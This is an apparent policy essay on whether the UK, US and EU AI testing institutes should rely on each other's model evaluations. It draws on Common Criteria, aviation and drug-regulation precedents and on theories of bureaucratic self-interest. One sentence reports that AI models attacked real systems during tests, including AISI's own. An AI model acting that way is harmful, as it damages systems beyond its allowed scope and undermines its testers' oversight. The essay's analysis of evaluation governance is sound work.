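Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test a particular version of the product, and a national certification body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, other member countries accept that certificate, so a German manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the tests in Japan or the United States. The NSA, the agency behind the classified AI benchmark, runs the American certification programme and so already works with foreign test results in another field.

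Before a country can issue recognised certificates, experts from other members watch its certification body handle trial cases. They also reassess established bodies periodically. Some members accept certificates but do not issue them. Britain used to issue them and now only accepts them, which puts it close to giving up testing in this field.

Common Criteria has seven levels of assurance, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. They measure how thoroughly a laboratory has examined a product, so a product with a higher level isn't necessarily more secure. At EAL 2, the laboratory tests the product's functions, checks its basic design and looks for weaknesses that an attacker with limited skill could exploit. At EAL 4, it also examines some of the source code and assumes a more capable attacker.

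The first worldwide arrangement, from 2000, covered certificates up to EAL 4. The current one generally stops at EAL 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. Members can recognise products above that level if they have jointly written detailed requirements and tests for that type of product. They lowered the general limit in 2014 because they wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce, and results at higher levels depend more on a laboratory's own judgement.

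Smaller groups can go further, as several European countries do by recognising each other's smart card certificates at higher levels. BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* notes that this part of their agreement began with certification bodies in only four countries (Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands). The EU has since created its own certification scheme based on Common Criteria without having to leave the worldwide arrangement. CSEC, Sweden's certification body, has published procedures for running the two side by side.

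The national security exception is narrow. The earlier text on the Common Criteria website lets a member reject a certificate for a system that protects classified or similarly sensitive information, but "in respect of that application only". The current arrangement keeps this exception. A defence ministry could therefore demand its own tests before using a foreign firewall on a secret network, while the same country's tax office relied on the foreign certificate. Members can also reject a certificate if accepting it would break their own laws.

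The arrangement is a political commitment with no court to enforce it, and a member can leave by giving notice. A certificate doesn't oblige anyone to buy the product, and each government can ask for more than the certificate covers when it decides what its agencies may use.

### What made reliance possible

In all three fields, governments examined the partner's testers before relying on their results. CAISI and AISI could easily copy the FDA's method by having their staff watch each other test an open model. The international network's joint exercises are similar, but they mainly compare scores. An audit would also cover how an institute protects secrets, handles conflicts of interest and corrects its mistakes. AISI's report on its July 2026 testing incident would be useful evidence in such an audit.

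Partners also need to know when the tester changes. Under a rule like the one in aviation, the United States would have had to tell its partners when CAISI's leadership and name changed in 2026, and they could have asked for a meeting to review the arrangement.

The FAA and the FDA also have legal powers that CAISI lacks. A drug company that refuses an FDA inspection can lose access to the American market, so European regulators know that the company can't simply turn away an inspector who might find problems. An AI developer can turn CAISI away, though legislation could change that.

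The slow pace of the medicines agreement is not very encouraging for AI testing. The FDA took five years to assess 28 inspectorates, even though they already worked under common European rules. There are fewer AI institutes, and two governments could start by assessing each other's, but those institutes are still changing their methods.

### Standards and new versions

AI's lack of a settled test standard is the difference most likely to shrink. For now it rules out mutual recognition, but a government can still rely on a partner's measurements, as drug regulators rely on each other's inspection reports. Governments could also follow aviation, where the exporting country's agency applies the importing country's rules. For instance, CAISI could run tests that the AI Office had chosen and report the scores without deciding what counts as a pass.

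Mutual recognition can narrow even under a mature standard. After 14 years of mutual recognition, Common Criteria members lowered the general limit from EAL 4 to EAL 2. Governments may likewise be able to recognise each other's AI benchmark scores long before they can recognise each other's expert red teaming, which also depends on the testers' judgement.

The MAX review also warned that rules can't anticipate every way the parts of a complex system interact, so a product can comply with every rule and still be unsafe. The same is surely true of AI models, so even a mature standard would leave some work for a second team.

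Frequent new versions are a harder problem. The MAX took nearly five years to certify, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months. Aviation regulators separate routine changes, which the partner accepts automatically, from those that need a new review. AI testers can't yet do this reliably, because a little extra training or better tools can greatly increase what a model can do. Even in aviation, sorting changes correctly depends on good information. Boeing changed MCAS during development, and the FAA did not fully understand the result.

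Better science could help testers predict which changes matter, and automated tests could quickly check each new version against the last. Models will keep changing this quickly as long as companies compete to improve them, even if standards get better.

The medicines agreement suggests a partial solution, since regulators inspect the factory rather than every pill. AI regulators could similarly rely on each other's inspections of how a developer tests its models, contains them during tests and guards them against theft. The findings would remain useful for several versions of a model, but they would not show how dangerous a particular model was.

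### Secrecy and concentrated developers

Regulators in all three fields handle confidential information, mostly trade secrets. The FAA and EASA have a right to each other's design data, and the FDA signed confidentiality commitments before it began exchanging inspection reports. AI institutes could make similar agreements to share a developer's secrets, if the developer consented or the law allowed it.

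When a test involves secrets about weapons or weaknesses in computer systems, the more useful it is for judging the danger, the more it may help an attacker. This problem will remain however mature the standards become. Governments could limit its effects by copying the narrow exception in Common Criteria, relying on a partner's results for ordinary public use and running their own tests only on models that will handle classified material.

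Mistakes about AI models can also be harder to reverse. Regulators can ground an aircraft if they find they were wrong about it, and the medicines agreement requires an alert system so that both sides hear quickly about defects and recalls. A developer can similarly withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. That will not change as standards mature. False reassurance about an open model is therefore especially harmful, whichever government gives it, and a second check is more useful before release than after.

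AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China, but aircraft manufacturing is also concentrated. Boeing and Airbus make most large airliners, and most countries rely on the FAA or EASA because they build none themselves. Aviation differs in that Boeing is American and Airbus is European, so each agency needs the other's approval for its own manufacturers and has a strong reason to keep the arrangement fair. Drug factories on both sides of the Atlantic create a similar balance.

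Allies have no such balance in frontier AI. The United States builds most of the models that Britain and the EU want to test, and American developers don't need a British certificate to sell in Britain. If Washington withholds a result or a model, its allies have few comparable products to withhold in return. They can offer other things, such as AISI's skill at breaking safeguards and the EU's control over access to its market. These could support a fairer exchange, but better test standards alone would not create one. That would require new developers outside the United States, or an American government that valued its allies' testing enough to share its own.

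## Institutional self-interest: the argument and the evidence

Some of the reasons governments give for running their own tests also serve the interests of the agencies that run them. An agency that tests models keeps its budget, specialists and contact with developers, and may lose some of these if it accepts a partner's results instead. The best evidence of such self-interest comes from inside the American government, where agencies fought over testing in 2026 even though they serve the same president under the same laws. The evidence from dealings between governments is weaker, because an agency that cared only about safety would often behave the same way.

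### Why an agency would want to keep its own tests

A testing institute relies mainly on its findings to persuade ministers to fund it, specialists to work for it, and companies to let it examine unreleased models. If it announced that an ally had already tested the latest model well enough, it would have less to show for its funding, and its best staff might leave for an AI developer. Staff could argue for doing their own tests without being dishonest, since people who have spent years testing models sincerely think the work is important. "Sovereignty", a country's right to decide for itself, gives them a respectable reason to continue, and the term is vague enough that they can invoke it without explaining what the ally's test missed.

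The economist William Niskanen formalized the budget part of this argument mathematically in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that officials want the largest budget they can get and that politicians know roughly what a service is worth but not what it costs to provide. Under these assumptions, an agency can keep expanding until the total cost of its work equals the total value.

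Suppose, as an invented example, that Q evaluations a year are worth 10Q − 0.1Q² to a government, in units of £100,000, so each extra one is worth a little less than the one before. Each costs £600,000. The government gains most from 20 evaluations, which are worth £16 million and cost £12 million. But politicians who can't see the true costs would still accept 40, which would double the agency's budget to £24 million and be worth £24 million, leaving the government with no net gain.

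Niskanen wanted more competition between agencies, because an agency with no rivals can hide its costs more easily. By that reasoning, a second tester makes it harder for the first to hide its costs, so critics of duplicate testing can't simply cite Niskanen for support.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter puts more weight on reputation than on money. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) describes how American agencies such as the Post Office won independence from politicians by convincing many different groups that they could do something nobody else could. *Reputation and Power* (2010) applies the idea to the Food and Drug Administration. If the theory holds for AI, testers will willingly share methods but resist any arrangement that makes them look replaceable. Fear of blame would also make officials reluctant to rely on a partner's tests, because a mistake would be easier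 to defend if their own experts had done the testing.

### Why overlap can be useful

In the 1960s, reformers tended to treat duplication in government as waste. The political scientist Martin Landau argued against them in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Engineers add spare parts because a machine with a spare stops working only if both parts fail. Landau thought overlapping agencies could protect a government in the same way.

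Suppose two institutes each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if half of each institute's risk comes from a fault they share, such as a broken benchmark, both will miss it about 11 per cent of the time. A second team therefore adds much less if it copies the first team's method.

Testing by two institutes also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags about 5 per cent of harmless models, and governments act on either warning, nearly 10 per cent of harmless models will face a needless delay.

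Landau's argument supports having testers who work differently, but they don't have to be in different countries. Two American laboratories with different methods could catch each other's mistakes as well as an American and a British one. A government that cites redundancy as a reason to run its own test should therefore be able to say how that test differs from its partner's.

### Money and staff

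The budgets are small by government standards. DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, allocated AISI £66 million for 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread evenly over four years, the new money would raise the yearly budget by half, to £90 million.

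ABC News reported in November that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer had earlier put CAISI's funding at about $15 million, though the two sources roughly agree about AISI's budget. Neither figure includes the NSA's spending on AI tests, which is secret. The only staffing comparison Transformer reported is that AISI has more than three times as many people as CAISI.

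Figures for the AI Office are vaguer. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small but gives no headcount or testing budget. Christoph also cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Niskanen's theory fits these figures poorly. Until October, AISI's budget was due to fall and then stay flat for four years, even though the models it tests were improving quickly. But an agency can want a larger budget without getting one. The October increase followed a summer in which AI models attacked real systems during tests, including AISI's own. A more dangerous technology is a good reason to spend more on testing, but it also gives an agency that wants to grow a strong argument for more money, so the increase is weak evidence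 of anyone's motives.

### The American contest over who tests

The dispute over which American agency should test AI models is useful evidence of how agencies behave, because sovereignty can't explain a dispute within one government. It became public in May 2026, according to Uren's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026). The national cyber director had proposed a centre for evaluating models within the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Commerce officials resisted, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, revealed the split and quotes one person calling it a "knife fight". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a third side of pro-industry officials.

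CAISI had just announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It then took the announcement off its website because of "sensitivity" from the White House, according to the *Washington Post*, which Uren cites.

The security agencies had a good case for taking part, but no single agency had all the expertise. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told a conference that it would be "insane" to deny the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools, but he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. Uren similarly argues that the intelligence agencies understand hacking, but that CAISI had a head start in testing models and the NSA does not specialise in biological and chemical weapons.

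The June order gave the classified tests to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports that this resulted from pressure by officials who wanted the traditional security agencies to handle AI security. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing, according to the *Wall Street Journal* story that Gizmodo summarises. The *Journal* called the order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

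CISA was an odd choice if the only aim was to assign testing to the most capable agencies. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University. The order also doesn't specify where CISA or the NSA will get the people and money for testing.

By October, the White House wanted more direct control of CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story in The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Officials from the White House and the Commerce Department gave accounts that favoured their own institutions. The White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce, while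 the senior Commerce official said that Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre.

Outsiders also disagree about the effect of moving CAISI closer to the White House. Critics told ABC News that officials might soften the centre's findings to please the AI industry, while others thought the centre could gain prominence and perhaps funding.

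The winning agencies gained early access to models and more influence over what happens to them, which probably mattered more than money. CAISI's $10 million would make little difference to the NSA, whose secret budget runs to billions, and CISA took on more work with fewer people. Carpenter's theory therefore seems to fit better than Niskanen's, though much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials with a stake in the outcome. Still, if American agencies compete this hard with one another over testing, similar motives may well affect how they treat a foreign partner.

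### What officials say testing is for

Some official statements describe testing as a way to gain influence or industrial advantage. When Lutnick renamed CAISI in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", according to Mitchell. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Budd links the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models to the "fight to maintain American leadership in AI".

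British statements are less direct. AISI says it wants to build "the world's leading understanding" of advanced AI risks, and its tasks include informing allied governments. In one journalist's judgement, AISI "keeps the UK in touch with the US and China" (Taylor, *The UK's AI Security Institute*, 2026). The government announced AISI's extra money in a package that was also meant to help British AI companies grow (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

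Stan (2026) reports in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that a minister, speaking about cyber defence the same week, said Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The remark was not about national testing, though it can sound like an argument for it.

These statements are good evidence that governments want more from their testers than safety, but much weaker evidence that anyone has refused a partner's result for the sake of influence. Wanting influence can even give AISI a reason to encourage its allies to rely on its findings, because it becomes more important when they do. A purely self-interested institute would want everyone to rely on it while it relied on nobody. If each institute published how often it had used a partner's results in place of its own test, readers could better judge whether institutes behave this way.

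### What duplicate tests cost

There appears to be no published estimate of what duplicate AI tests cost, so only a rough calculation is possible. If CAISI had received $15 million a year, the higher of the two reported figures, from its founding in November 2023 until May 2026, it would have received about $37.5 million by the time it announced more than 40 evaluations. That is less than $1 million for each. This figure overstates CAISI's own cost, because the centre also does research and standards work, but it leaves out specialists on loan from other agencies and any computing power developers provide.

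Another method is to estimate the cost from staff time. If ten specialists spend six weeks on a model, that is 60 person-weeks, or about 1.3 person-years after allowing for holidays. At an assumed £150,000 per person-year, including overheads, the staff would cost about £200,000, excluding computing.

Even at $1 million a test, four governments that each tested the same 15 models in a year would spend only $60 million in total. If one good test of each model were enough, $45 million of that would be duplication, a little over half of AISI's current yearly budget.

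Testing also burdens developers, though there seem to be no public figures on how much. They lend engineers, prepare versions without safeguards and sometimes supply computing power. Delay probably matters more to them. If three governments each need two weeks, the company waits two weeks when they test at the same time and six when they take turns. Six weeks is a long time for a company that releases a new version every few months. The American request of September 2026 to test before AISI could therefore have delayed developers more than simultaneous tests would.

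Duplicate testing also takes up the time of skilled testers, who are scarcer than money. This seems a better objection to it than the expense. *AI Safety Institutes* points out that public institutes have to compete with generously funded AI companies for engineers. A specialist who spends a month repeating a partner's hacking test can't spend that month on a danger that nobody has examined.

### The case for keeping national testers

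Defenders of national testing reply that a government without its own testers can't judge a partner's report. Allies faced this problem during the Fable 5 shutdown. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal similarly argued in 1990 that a company needs to do some research of its own to recognise and use discoveries made elsewhere.

Occasional checks could keep a government's testers in practice. Suppose a partner reports 20 results in a year, of which 5 are seriously wrong. If a government repeated 4 of the 20 tests, chosen at random, it would have a 72 per cent chance of including at least one of the bad ones. It would repeat only a fifth of the partner's work, and the partner would have reason to be careful with all 20 tests because it wouldn't know which ones the government would choose.

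Defenders also point out that a partner may withhold results or change its policy, and the United States did both in 2026. In November, the Office of the National Cyber Director sent a letter refusing to release documents about the testing framework, according to The Information. The same office had reportedly asked companies to keep new models from AISI. A government that had closed its own laboratory would have been in a weak position, because hiring testers and winning developers' trust takes time.

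This is a persuasive reason to keep a team that tests what the partner withholds, but it doesn't justify repeating the tests the partner shares. It also applies more to some partners than to others. AISI has a planned budget until 2030, while CAISI's leadership was still unsettled in November 2026, so the United States could depend on AISI more safely than Britain could depend on CAISI.

### Telling the motives apart

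An agency that wants to protect the public and one that wants to protect itself would both ask for early access, hire good testers and warn that foreign tests might miss something. Either motive could also explain why AISI published an embarrassing account of its July 2026 testing incident. Publishing it suggests that the institute puts safety above appearances, but Carpenter's theory would also predict this if the institute thought that hiding the incident would damage trust in it more. Many officials surely have both motives.

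An institute's choice of tests gives some indication of its motives. One that mainly wants to reduce danger would use a partner's results to decide what to test next, whereas one that wants attention would repeat whatever makes headlines. AISI's Zero Energy simulation was harder than its earlier ones, so it added to the public evidence, but outsiders can't tell whether it repeated a classified American test.

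Cases where a government gives up work, as Britain did with Common Criteria certificates, are also informative. None of the main AI institutes appears to have stopped testing for a major danger because a partner was doing it well.

To learn more about whether an institute repeats a partner's tests to protect its budget, ministers could guarantee that budget for several years, whether or not it repeats the tests. If its staff then chose other work, they had probably been protecting the budget. If they still wanted to repeat the tests, there would have to be another reason.

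A partner could run a similar experiment by offering full access, as country A did in the invented example. With that access, an institute that still distrusted the partner's competence could say what was wrong. No government appears to have publicly made such an offer for a closed frontier model.

### Proposals for partial reliance

Several writers have suggested ways to share some tests and keep others national. They say little about who would lose, so the last column of this table is an inference from each proposal.

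| Proposal | What governments would share | What each would keep | Who would give something up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, for AISI and the AI Office | Tools, interpretations and some results | Tests that need sensitive information or access, and its own risk thresholds | The AI Office would follow AISI's lead on new methods, and AISI would have to adapt its reports to European needs |
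| Division by theme, from *AI Safety Institutes* | Results in each institute's field | Decisions about what to do with the results | Every institute would stop most testing outside its field |
| Division by region, from the same article | Results on models from each region | Decisions about what to do with the results | Britain and the EU would give up testing most American models |
| Portable compliance information, from Christoph | Information that the AI Office collects about how developers comply | Enforcement | Developers would lose some control over who sees their information |

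The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the most detailed account of cooperation, which it sorts into four levels: working together, adapting to each other's plans, exchanging information, and staying separate. The choice depends mainly on how sensitive the information is and how much each side would gain. In its brief, the Initiative suggests that AISI and the AI Office jointly test models after release, recognise some of each other's results, and agree on who evaluates which systems. They could also share the cost of rotating researchers between the two offices.

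Under this plan, AISI might lead research into new methods and the most advanced capabilities, while the AI Office worked on standardising tests and fitting them into regulation. AISI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers could help the AI Office, and help developers show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the brief, specialisation works best when both sides benefit equally. If a tool or result is useful only in the country that produced it, the other side gets nothing in return for leaving that work to its partner.

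One of its suggestions is that each institute interpret the results separately where methods are uncertain. This would save a lot of testing with little disadvantage to either side. Two teams could read the same transcripts and reach their own conclusions, which might catch a mistaken judgement without running the test again. But they could not catch a fault in the original test that left no trace in the transcripts.

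The brief's main weakness is that it keeps many of the most important tests separate, including sensitive national security tests before release. It also dates from March 2025, when AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had done no technical evaluations, so at least at first, Europe would probably have relied on Britain more than Britain relied on Europe.

A division by region would be worse for governments that fear dependence, because American agencies would test nearly all the leading closed models. A division by theme would be more balanced but would still require concessions. Britain could reasonably ask for biology, since its October package also included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. The United States might take hacking, and the EU harmful manipulation. AISI would then have to give up the hacking tests that have brought it much of its recent attention, and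 the United States would have to trust a foreign institute's judgement on biological weapons. *AI Safety Institutes* itself lists confidentiality, different legal mandates and unequal technical skill as obstacles to cooperation.

In a milder version, one institute would lead in each field while the others repeated a random sample of its tests and added tasks for their own languages and laws. Britain would keep a few hacking specialists and the United States would keep its biologists, so either could return to full testing if the other stopped sharing. The leading institute would have to show its partners its methods and transcripts. If the United States led on hacking, the NSA would have to share results it now classifies, which would probably be the hardest concession to get.
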